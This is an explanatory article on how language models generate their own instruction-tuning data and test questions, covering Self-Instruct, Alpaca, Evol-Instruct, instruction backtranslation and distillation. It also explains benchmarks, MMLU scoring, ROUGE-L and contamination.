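# Self-Instruct and model-written test questions: how language models generate training data and new benchmark problems

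## What are instruction tuning, benchmarks and contamination?

In Self-Instruct, a language model writes most of the data that people then use to train it. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, gave a model a small set of human-written tasks, had it produce thousands more, automatically discarded faulty and repetitive ones, and trained the same model on the rest. Researchers have since used this process for testing too. They have models write new questions, often by altering those in an existing test, and then compare models on the new questions.

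### Pretrained models and few-shot prompting

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Repeating this step produces whole paragraphs, one token at a time. Developers first pretrain the network by running a huge body of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training text for models of that generation included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites. Pretraining also teaches the network facts, because predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry.

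A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a request. For example, a line like "Name three uses of copper" often appears in worksheets on the web, so a likely continuation is another worksheet question. When Wang and colleagues gave task descriptions to plain GPT-3, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have.

Few-shot prompting gets around this without further training. The user puts a few solved examples before the new problem, which makes a solution in the same form the most likely continuation. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way on multiple-choice questions. Their prompt contained a line naming the subject, up to five questions with answers, the new question with its options, and finally the word "Answer:".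 They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its answer. GPT-3 got 43.9% right with the solved examples and about 37.7% without them, a setup called zero-shot. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, the largest with 13 billion parameters, scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it does what a user asks. An instruction states a task in ordinary language ("Correct the grammar of this sentence"), sometimes with an input to work on (the sentence). The developer combines the instruction and any input into a prompt and trains the model to generate the response, using the same token-by-token prediction as in pretraining. The aim is for the model to also follow instructions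 that were not in its training data.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of instruction tuning on GPT-3 using 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a human-written collection of language tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt. They scored outputs from 0 to 100 by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. Plain GPT-3 scored 6.8. It scored 37.9 after tuning on about 50,000 examples from PromptSource, a different human-written collection, and 49.5 after tuning instead on a similar number from the training part of Super-NaturalInstructions. The last score slightly overstates the method's benefit because the training and test tasks shared a style and format.

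Writing those pairs takes inventiveness to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them correctly, and people who have both are expensive. The collections were also narrow. Contributors tended to write up popular tasks from language-processing research, so the collections covered only part of what users might want and few of the ways they might phrase it. OpenAI had better data for InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, because it could use real requests from its users along with the work of human annotators. But that data was private, so researchers elsewhere could not train on it.

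Model-written data has since become common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models in the training mix, along with public web text and public and private datasets, but does not give the proportions.

### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that anyone can run different models on it and compare the results. In a multiple-choice benchmark, one item consists of a question, its answer options and an answer key, the answer on record as correct. The usual score is accuracy:

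accuracy = (items on which the model's choice matches the key) ÷ (all items)

School examiners call this number-right scoring. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a model can correctly answer a share *k* of four-option items without guessing and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Under these assumptions, GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to correctly answering about a quarter of the items without guessing.

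To offset lucky guesses, examiners can deduct 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where *n* is the number of options. With four options, a blind guesser then gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, which averages to zero. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested this and several other schemes on 31 language models. Deducting points for wrong answers left the ranking of the models close to the one based on plain accuracy. The ranking changed more when models had to pick out the wrong options or keep answering until they were right. Guessing therefore inflates the scores of weak models but has little effect on the ranking.

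A benchmark score is informative only if the test questions are new to the model. A network with billions of parameters can memorize many question-and-answer pairs word for word, and high marks on those questions would be little evidence of how well it answers new ones. Developers therefore separate training data, which they use to adjust the parameters, from test data, which they hold back until the end. Benchmarks often include a third portion, the validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as the wording of a prompt.

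### MMLU

Researchers who generate new tests from old ones often start with Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It covers 57 subjects across the humanities, the social sciences, science and mathematics, and other fields such as medicine and accounting. Every question has four options, A to D. Some subjects are tested at more than one level, such as high school and professional psychology.

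Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, material for undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The high school psychology questions resemble those on American Advanced Placement exams, and the professional psychology questions come from practice material for the psychologists' licensing exam.

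Hendrycks and colleagues reported a total of 15,908 questions, but their splits add up to 15,904: five per subject as solved examples for few-shot prompts, 1,540 for validation and 14,079 for the test. The test set in current use has 14,042 questions, with at least 100 per subject.

An invented item, which does not come from MMLU, shows the format:

A market has one seller and many buyers. What is it called?

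- (A) monopsony
- (B) monopoly
- (C) oligopoly
- (D) perfect competition

The key is B, monopoly. The wrong options, which test writers call distractors, are all terms from the same chapter of an economics textbook. A monopsony has one buyer, an oligopoly has a few sellers, and perfect competition has many sellers. Monopsony is a good distractor because somebody who half remembers the chapter could easily pick it.

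The benchmark looked very hard in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 69% on its best subject, US foreign policy, and 26% on college chemistry. In October 2026, Li, Chang and colleagues reported scores for six recent general-purpose models, each run once, in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*.

| Test-taker | Accuracy on MMLU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25.0% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
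| Crowd workers without specialist knowledge | 34.5% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 43.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Human experts (estimate) | 89.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.5% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.8% | Li and colleagues |
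| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | Li and colleagues |

Five of the six models score above the expert estimate. For that estimate, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile human score where an exam's results were public (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.1 is not in the table because Li and colleagues did not run it, but Anthropic reports that it averages 94.0% on Global MMLU, which extends the test to 42 languages.

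The ranking of the leading models deserves little weight. Rewording the prompt has moved MMLU scores by around 4 to 5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the leading models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemini 3.8 Flash, span only 3.7 points. Published scores are even harder to compare because some testers give the model solved examples first and others do not. The scores compiled for Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) mix both methods. Faulty questions may also explain part of the gap between these scores and 100%, since Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

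Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates the top models. Developers have responded by dropping MMLU from their announcements. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked in August 2026 for published scores from four leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and found no MMLU result for any of them. They did find one for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that scores far below those four on harder tests. Its MMLU score was 90.6%, almost the same as Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

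There is also some doubt about what the single number measures. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models with openly available weights. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, and concluded that the total score mostly reflects how well a model retrieves facts and reflects its reasoning much less. Someone who picked the 50 best models by total score for a job heavy in reasoning would miss about 22% of the models they would have picked using the science and mathematics questions. The monopoly item is an example of a retrieval question, because anyone who knows the word can answer it without reasoning.

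### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data. Suppose the monopoly item belonged to a benchmark and a revision website had posted it with its key. A developer's web crawler copies the page into the pretraining text, and the model later chooses "monopoly" because that word followed the question in training. It gets the same credit as a model that learned the definition from a textbook and applied it, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. A reworded question, such as "Which market structure has a single seller?", would also contaminate the data if it appeared with its answer. A textbook's definition of monopoly would not, because the test is supposed to reward learning from such definitions. MMLU is easy to contaminate because its questions were on public websites before the benchmark existed. Contamination can produce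 what Stanford HAI calls "falsely inflated scores", and even the suspicion of it can do damage. In 2025, critics suggested that Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark test data, which the company disputed.

### Why models came to write both

Researchers began using language models to generate training data because writing instructions by hand is slow and costs money, and people mostly write about familiar tasks. They also began using models to write test questions because strong models soon score near the maximum on a fixed benchmark, and experts cannot write replacements fast enough. The benchmark's questions also spread across the web, where later models will train on them.

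## How does Self-Instruct make a model write its own training data?

Wang and colleagues tried Self-Instruct in late 2022 on the largest GPT-3 model, which had only been pretrained. Each new instruction that passed the automatic filtering went into a shared pool, which supplied examples for later prompts.

The Self-Instruct procedure has lasted better than GPT-3 and its scores, which are long obsolete. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* still describes the procedure in detail and presents a newer method as an extension of it.

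### Writing new instructions

The pool starts with 175 seed tasks, which Wang and coauthors wrote with their labmates at the University of Washington without consulting existing datasets. Each seed has one instruction and one instance, meaning an input (if the task needs one) and a correct output. Twenty-five of the seeds are classification tasks, where only a few answers are possible, such as deciding whether an email is a promotion. The other 150 are open-ended, such as writing to a recruiter to turn down a job.

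Each prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists eight numbered instructions from the pool, and ends with "Task 9:" and a blank. This format suits a pretrained model because the most likely continuation of a list of eight tasks is a ninth. GPT-3 continues the list until it stops by itself, reaches the length limit, or gets to task 16. Each prompt therefore gives at most seven new instructions, so the full run must have taken at least about 7,500 prompts.

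Six of the eight listed instructions are human-written seeds, and GPT-3 wrote the other two in earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues included those two for variety. The six human-written ones presumably also limit drift, because GPT-3's own instructions never make up more than a quarter of the list. A sampling setting called the presence penalty also encourages variety by making tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again.

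### Writing inputs and outputs

An instruction can't be used for training without a response for the model to learn from. One of GPT-3's instructions was "Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic." To turn it into an instance, the researchers put it at the end of a prompt containing several seed tasks with their inputs and outputs. GPT-3 then wrote an input (the topic was the importance of being honest) and an output (a line about honesty, credited to Thomas Jefferson). Wang and colleagues call this the input-first approach. If a task needs no input, GPT-3 writes only the output.

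Input-first generation worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, because language models produce typical sentences and most of those contain no errors. Most instances therefore had the same label, and a model trained on them could learn to answer "no error" every time.

For these tasks, the researchers used an output-first approach, in which GPT-3 writes the possible labels and then an input to fit each one, so rare labels get inputs too. For a sentiment task, it writes "positive" and a cheerful sentence, then "negative" and a disappointed one. The approach did not fully solve the problem, and Wang and colleagues still list unbalanced labels among the method's limitations.

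The pipeline therefore has to determine whether each new instruction describes a classification task before it can write any instances. GPT-3 also does this. Its prompt contains 31 seed instructions, 12 for classification tasks and 19 for other tasks, each followed by the question "Is it classification?" and a yes or no. The new instruction comes last, and GPT-3 fills in the answer.

### The filters and ROUGE-L

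Simple rules then remove the results that are easiest to recognise as bad:

- instructions too similar to one already in the pool
- instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because a text-only model usually can't do those tasks
- instructions that are too long or too short
- instances that duplicate another, or that share an input with another but have a different output
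- instances whose output just repeats the input

No rule checks whether an output is correct.

For similarity, Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, the same measure by which they later scored the models' answers. It belongs to a family of measures that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced for grading automatic summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. Let *L* be the length of that series, *m* the number of words in one text and *n* the number in the other. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of measures for generated code, gives the calculation in three parts:

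- precision = *L*/*n*, the share of the new text that matches the reference
- recall = *L*/*m*, the share of the reference that the new text recovers
- ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), when precision and recall count equally

Putting the first two into the third and simplifying leaves

ROUGE-L = 2*L* ÷ (*m* + *n*)

The result runs from 0, for texts with no word in common, to 1, for identical texts. Researchers often multiply it by 100.

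A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. Suppose the pool contains the seven-word instruction "Write a short poem about the sea", and GPT-3 proposes "Write a short story about the sea". Six words match in order, so the proposal scores 12/14, or 0.86, and the filter rejects it. "Compose brief verses on the ocean" asks for the same thing as the original, but only one of its six words, "the", matches, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and enters the pool.

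The rule also rejects instructions for tasks that are different. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into German" score 0.8, so the pool can hold only one of them. Two seven-word instructions can share four words (0.57) but not five (0.71). An undetected paraphrase only wastes a little space in a training set, but it does more harm when it repeats a test question.

### Fine-tuning

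Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, and instruction tuning is one kind of it. When Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the generated data, they varied the layout at random, for example by including or omitting "Task:" before the instruction or "Output:" at the end of the prompt, so that the model would not depend on one format. Training adjusted GPT-3's parameters only to better predict the output, not the instruction.

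Training ran on OpenAI's servers and made two passes through the data. OpenAI did not disclose which parameters it updated, so nobody outside the company can reproduce this step exactly. Training cost $338, and generating the data cost about $600. At two cents per thousand tokens, that implies about 30 million tokens of prompts and output.

### What GPT-3 wrote

The run produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed, and 82,439 instances. Classification tasks made up 11,584 of the instructions. Instructions averaged 16 words and outputs 19. Each instruction had only about 1.6 instances on average, but this probably did little harm. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) had found in *Super-NaturalInstructions* that a model's results on unfamiliar tasks kept improving as they added training tasks, but stopped improving after 64 instances per task.

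Wang and colleagues checked how varied the instructions were by using a parser to pick out each one's main verb and its object, such as "write" and "essay". The 20 most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, accounted for just 14% of the instructions.

One of the paper's authors then judged 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance of each.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
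| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

With a sample of 200, the last figure could easily be off by seven points either way. The only annotator also had a stake in the method and may have judged generously. The published examples of fully valid data include an incorrect explanation of how to tie shoelaces, which tells the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end.

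The invalid examples fail in various ways. GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a snippet of Python code. Another instruction was to identify an author's attitude to part-time work, but GPT-3 put the passage in the output, before the answer, instead of in the input. A third instruction consisted only of "The house on fire! go!", and the output recommended fetching a pan of water from the kitchen.

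### Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions

The first test used the 119 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks on which plain GPT-3 scored 6.8 ROUGE-L points. Each task had 100 instances, and many were classification tasks from language research, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After training on its own data, GPT-3 scored 39.9. Summaries of the paper still quote this as a "33% absolute improvement", but it is a gain of about 33 ROUGE-L points and does not mean that GPT-3 solved another third of the tasks.

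InstructGPT-001, an early version of OpenAI's instruction-tuned model, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues left the newer InstructGPT models out of this test because OpenAI had trained them on recent user data, which probably included the test.

ROUGE-L exaggerates how bad plain GPT-3 was. If the right answer is "positive" and a model writes "positive" followed by 99 words of unrelated text, only one word matches, so the score is 2/101, or about 2 points out of 100. Wang and colleagues let the models generate up to 1,024 tokens, and plain GPT-3 often didn't stop when it should have. It scored 6.8, below the 14.2 that Wang, Mishra and colleagues got by copying the input as the answer.

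Wang, Mishra and colleagues also ran GPT-3 on these tasks with two solved examples in each prompt. It scored 45.0, higher than the self-instructed model without examples. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier, two-example experiment used 20 instances per task and cut outputs off at 128 tokens. Copying the answer from one of the solved examples also scores 28.5 by itself. Still, GPT-3 could evidently do a good part of these tasks before anyone tuned it.

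ROUGE-L ranks models fairly well. Wang, Mishra and colleagues compared several models' average ROUGE-L scores with how often crowd workers rated the models' answers at least as good as the reference, and found a correlation of 0.998. For classification tasks, the correlation between ROUGE-L and plain accuracy was 0.970. ROUGE-L is much less reliable on individual tasks. For example, a model asked to correct "She go to school every day" scores 0.83 if it returns the sentence unchanged.

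### Human ratings on new tasks

Research benchmarks are a poor sample of what people ask for, so Wang and colleagues wrote a second test of 252 tasks with ordinary users in mind. They covered areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, with one instance per task. Two of the people who had written the tasks graded the models' answers:

- A: valid and satisfying
- B: acceptable, with minor errors
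- C: relevant, but with significant errors
- D: irrelevant or invalid

The graders worked independently, with the answers in random order and the models' names hidden. They agreed moderately on the exact grade (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58) and more closely on whether an answer was acceptable, meaning A or B (0.75). The published results come from one grader, and the other grader's results showed the same trends.

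The self-instructed GPT-3 got an A for its tips on staying calm during a class presentation. It got a D when asked to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration, because it returned almost the same sentence.

The table shows these grades, from the version Wang and colleagues published in 2023, next to the ROUGE-L scores. All of these results are for models from 2022 or earlier.

| Model | Super-NaturalInstructions, ROUGE-L | New tasks, answers graded A or B (of 252) |
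|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 | 1 |
| GPT-3 tuned on PromptSource | 37.9 | 75 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 104 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 161 |
| GPT-3 tuned on both Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions data | 51.6 | 137 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 173 |
| InstructGPT-002 | not run | 208 |
| InstructGPT-003 | not run | 222 |

Each kind of training data did best on the test that most resembled it. The model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored almost ten points higher on that dataset's own benchmark than the model trained on model-written data, but did much worse on the new tasks. Adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the Self-Instruct data raised the benchmark score but lowered the number of acceptable answers on the new tasks from 161 to 137.

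That is also a reason to be cautious about the result on the new tasks. The same research group wrote the seeds and those 252 tasks, and the seeds are closer in wording to the new tasks than to the benchmark's tasks (an average ROUGE-L of 0.34 with the nearest match, against 0.21). The comparison with InstructGPT-001 is probably more informative, since OpenAI had also built that model for user requests. Self-Instruct came within 12 answers of it, or about 5 percentage points, at a cost of less than $1,000.

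### Why faulty data still helped

More than four in ten outputs in the training set were wrong or unacceptable, but the training still worked. Wang and colleagues attribute this to most of the faulty instances having the correct format or being partly right. A wrong answer still addresses the request, has about the right length, and then stops, and these are most of the things plain GPT-3 failed to do. The errors also vary between instances while the format stays the same, so training reinforces the format far more than any one error.

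Self-Instruct's own data supports this. A copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 175 human-written seeds alone earned an A on 31.0% of its answers to the new tasks. Untuned GPT-3 earned no As, and a copy tuned on about 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions earned them on 29.4% of its answers. Training on all the generated data raised the share to 44.4%, with almost all of the gain coming in the first 16,000 or so instructions. When the models were tested on Super-NaturalInstructions instead, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions.

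Much of the improvement came from showing GPT-3 what a response looks like, and a small number of examples was enough for that. The generated data raised the share of responses graded A by about 13 percentage points, but the much larger gain on Super-NaturalInstructions came mostly from the change of format.

Few-shot prompting similarly tolerates errors. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in a prompt's solved examples with random ones, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 1.6%. Even labels that were always wrong worked better than having no examples, though they lowered GPT-J's classification accuracy by nearly 10% compared with correct labels.

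A later experiment found the same pattern in training, with a stronger model and harder problems. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions on about 4,600 long worked solutions to mathematics problems, written by another model. They then damaged the solutions in different ways and repeated the training.

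| Training data | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions with 70% of the digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions with all the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct solutions with every digit randomised | 2.7% |

The model still learned something from solutions with wrong answers but nothing from those with shuffled steps. The paper describes the loss from wrong answers as only 3.2 points, though that is a third of the 9.6 points gained from correct solutions. Training on solutions with every digit randomised made the model much worse.

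### Where the tolerance for errors ends

Wang and colleagues also measured how much GPT-3's bad answers had hurt its training. They kept its instructions and inputs, had InstructGPT-003 write new outputs for all of them, and trained GPT-3 on the result. The share of A grades rose from 44.4% to 54.4%, a gain nearly as large as the one from adding generated data to the seeds. Some of the improvement in grades may come from the stronger model's style as well as its accuracy. Several later methods build on this result by using a better model to write the answers.

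The data looked even worse when other models were trained on it. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a study with the same first author as Self-Instruct, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA separately on twelve instruction datasets. Only the Self-Instruct data lowered the model's MMLU score, from 42.3% to 30.4%. It also lowered the model's scores on grade-school mathematics, from 14.5% to 11.0%, and on a programming test, from 28.6% to 12.5%.

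The same study used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of InstructGPT-003 on 805 open-ended instructions, including the 252 that Wang and colleagues wrote for their human evaluation. LLaMA trained on the Self-Instruct data won 5.0% of the comparisons. GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers, and outputs in the Self-Instruct data average 29 tokens, so length explains part of the low win rate. The MMLU result is harder to dismiss. It doesn't contradict the GPT-3 experiment, because that experiment didn't test whether self-instruction preserved factual knowledge, and because GPT-3 learned from its own output while LLaMA learned from another model's. But it does mean that a score of 39.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions isn't evidence of a generally better model.

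Errors also matter more when a model already responds in the right form. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) worked with Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained to follow instructions and to reason. They gave it questions without answers, had it write solutions, and trained it on them. When they did not filter the solutions, its scores on two sets of programming problems fell.

Lee and Liang added the check that Self-Instruct lacks. The model judged each of its own solutions in three stages, which included checks of factuality and correctness. In the strictest version, it gave five verdicts per stage, and a solution entered the training set only if all fifteen were favourable. With eight attempts at each question, this version raised the model's scores on two mathematics competitions by 10.0 and 6.7 points. Filtered data also improved its programming. With only one or a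 few attempts per question, too few solutions pass the strict check to train on. Filtering may not always be necessary, since Lee and Liang cite an earlier method, Simple Self-Distillation, that improved code generation by training on raw outputs. Still, the most likely reason for the difference from GPT-3 is that Qwen3-4B already knew the format, so unfiltered solutions mainly taught it to repeat its own mistakes.

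## What did later methods change in how models write instructions?

Wang and colleagues had already improved Self-Instruct by using outputs from the stronger InstructGPT-003. Other groups soon changed the rest of the procedure.

### Alpaca and distillation

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had InstructGPT-003 write both the instructions and the outputs. They started from the same 175 seeds and got 52,000 distinct instructions, each with an output, for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100.

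Alpaca is an example of distillation, which means training a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the original Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so it could learn how to respond but little that it didn't already know. Alpaca's data also carried some of what InstructGPT-003 had learned from OpenAI's private user requests and paid annotators. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models, which is one reason the Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic use.

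The five students who built Alpaca blindly compared its answers with those of its teacher, InstructGPT-003, on the everyday tasks that Wang and colleagues had written. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, but the judges were few and had a stake in the result. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has been Dodoma since 1974. Its answers were short, like its teacher's.

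### Evol-Instruct

A model that continues a list of easy tasks tends to write another easy task, and most of Alpaca's instructions were easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which makes instructions harder by rewriting them one at a time. ChatGPT rewrote each of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions using one of six prompts picked at random.

Five of the prompts have ChatGPT make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding input such as code or a database table. The sixth is for writing a new instruction from the same field, about as difficult but on a rarer subject. Each harder rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because the team expected a model trained on a set full of extremely complex instructions to generalize badly.

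An invented example shows two rewrites in a row:

- Original: "How long does a 120-kilometre train journey take at 60 kilometres an hour?"
- With a constraint: "How long does a 120-kilometre train journey take at 60 kilometres an hour if the train also stops for five minutes at each of the three stations on the way?"
- With more reasoning: "How long does a 120-kilometre train journey take at 60 kilometres an hour if the train also stops for five minutes at each of the three stations on the way, and when must it leave to arrive ten minutes before a connection at 3 p.m.?"

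The journey takes two hours in the original and two and a quarter hours after the first rewrite, and the answer to the last version must also include a departure time, 12:35 p.m. Each rewrite changes the correct answer, so ChatGPT has to write a new one.

The pipeline discards a rewrite if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, or if phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt", appear in it. It also discards a rewrite if the response to it is under 80 words and contains "sorry", or contains only punctuation and words like "the" and "of". The original then returns to the pool for another try in the next round.

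After four rounds the team had about 250,000 instructions, including the ones it started with. If every rewrite had passed the filter, there would have been about 260,000, so the filter removed only around one rewrite in twenty. The filter's rules would not catch a wrong departure time for the train.

The team trained LLaMA on 70,000 of these instructions and compared the resulting model, WizardLM, with Vicuna, a LLaMA of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. Ten annotators ranked the answers blind. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test of 218 instructions, but only 3.8 points higher on the test that came with Vicuna. The smaller margin is probably the fairer estimate, although Vicuna's test has just 80 questions.

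On the hardest instructions, the human annotators preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT, by 42.9% to 35.0%. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred ChatGPT on the same instructions. The team attributed this disagreement partly to people's preference for tidy formatting.

A year later, *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the hand-written rewriting rules with rules that a model designs for each dataset. The model-designed rules gave better results in instruction following, mathematics and code.

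### Instruction backtranslation

Evol-Instruct rewrites existing instructions and uses a model to answer them. Instruction backtranslation starts with text written by a person, and a model generates an instruction that the text could answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, began with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and responses. They trained LLaMA on these pairs to predict the instruction from the response, then had it write instructions for about 502,000 web passages, each the text under a heading on a page. Given a passage about removing rust, such a model might write "How do I get rust off a cast-iron pan?"

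Many web passages aren't a good answer to any instruction, and some of the guessed instructions are poor. So a second copy of LLaMA, trained on the 3,200 pairs to write answers from instructions, rated every new pair on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues kept the pairs that scored at least 4.5, trained a better rater on them, and used it to score all the new pairs again. This second round left 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

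The model kept improving as Li and colleagues added more of the top-rated pairs, but adding pairs without this selection didn't improve it. Their 65-billion-parameter model, Humpback, beat InstructGPT-003 in 83.7% of comparisons on 805 prompts, as judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a LLaMA of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from the collection that supplied Humpback's seeds, beat InstructGPT-003 in 71.8%.

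Humpback also scored 59.0% on MMLU, up from 54.8% for plain LLaMA, whereas training on the original Self-Instruct data had lowered a smaller LLaMA's score by 12 points. Human-written web text selected by a model probably contains fewer invented facts than GPT-3's outputs. But Humpback scored lower than plain LLaMA on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects (78.9% versus 82.8%).

### Prescribing the topics

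Self-Instruct's word-overlap filter can reject repetitive instructions, but it can't add subjects that the generator never writes about. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) addressed this with Self-Align, a method described in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They wrote 20 types of question that a model tends to get wrong or can't answer, such as questions that require legal expertise or real-time information.

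LLaMA proposed topics, such as water, for each type of instruction. Sun and colleagues removed duplicate topics, then had LLaMA write instructions for a given type and topic. The type "legal expertise" and the topic "water" might give "Can a farmer dam a stream that runs on to a neighbour's land?" A person can read the list of types and add any that are missing, which isn't possible when all the variety comes from random sampling.

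Sun and colleagues combined these instructions with others that LLaMA wrote from the 175 Self-Instruct seeds. LLaMA then answered them using a prompt that contained 16 written principles, including one on out-of-date knowledge, and five examples of how to apply them. Sun and colleagues then trained LLaMA on the answers with the principles removed.

The resulting assistant, Dromedary, needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing and outscored InstructGPT-003 and Alpaca on benchmarks. Its scores reflect the principles as well as the wider range of topics, so they don't show how much the topics alone contributed.

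### The imitation criticism

By May 2023 several groups had announced that low-cost models trained to imitate ChatGPT nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on increasing amounts of ChatGPT output, up to 150 million tokens. On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

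However, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, on a programming test and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on more ChatGPT data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy both explain how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The copy's answer has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation is completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the field can judge the answers by little besides their layout.

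Gudibande and colleagues argued that a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data can't supply the knowledge a weak base model lacks. In another of their experiments, though, they had ChatGPT expand ten factual questions into 6,000, much as in Self-Instruct, and trained LLaMA on the result. LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. The ten seeds came from that benchmark's validation set, which must have helped, but LLaMA did acquire an ability when its training data exercised it, and ordinary chat logs mostly exercise the ability to chat.

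Later distillation gave student models more to learn from, because reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. In an experiment reported in *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.76% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini raised it to 54.78%. Worked solutions from Claude and Gemini models raised it almost as much.

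The untrained model scored below 1%, probably because it wasn't answering in the expected form, so part of the jump likely comes from learning the format. On MATH, a harder set, the model reached only 16.33% with the best worked solutions, compared with 11.25% with final answers alone.

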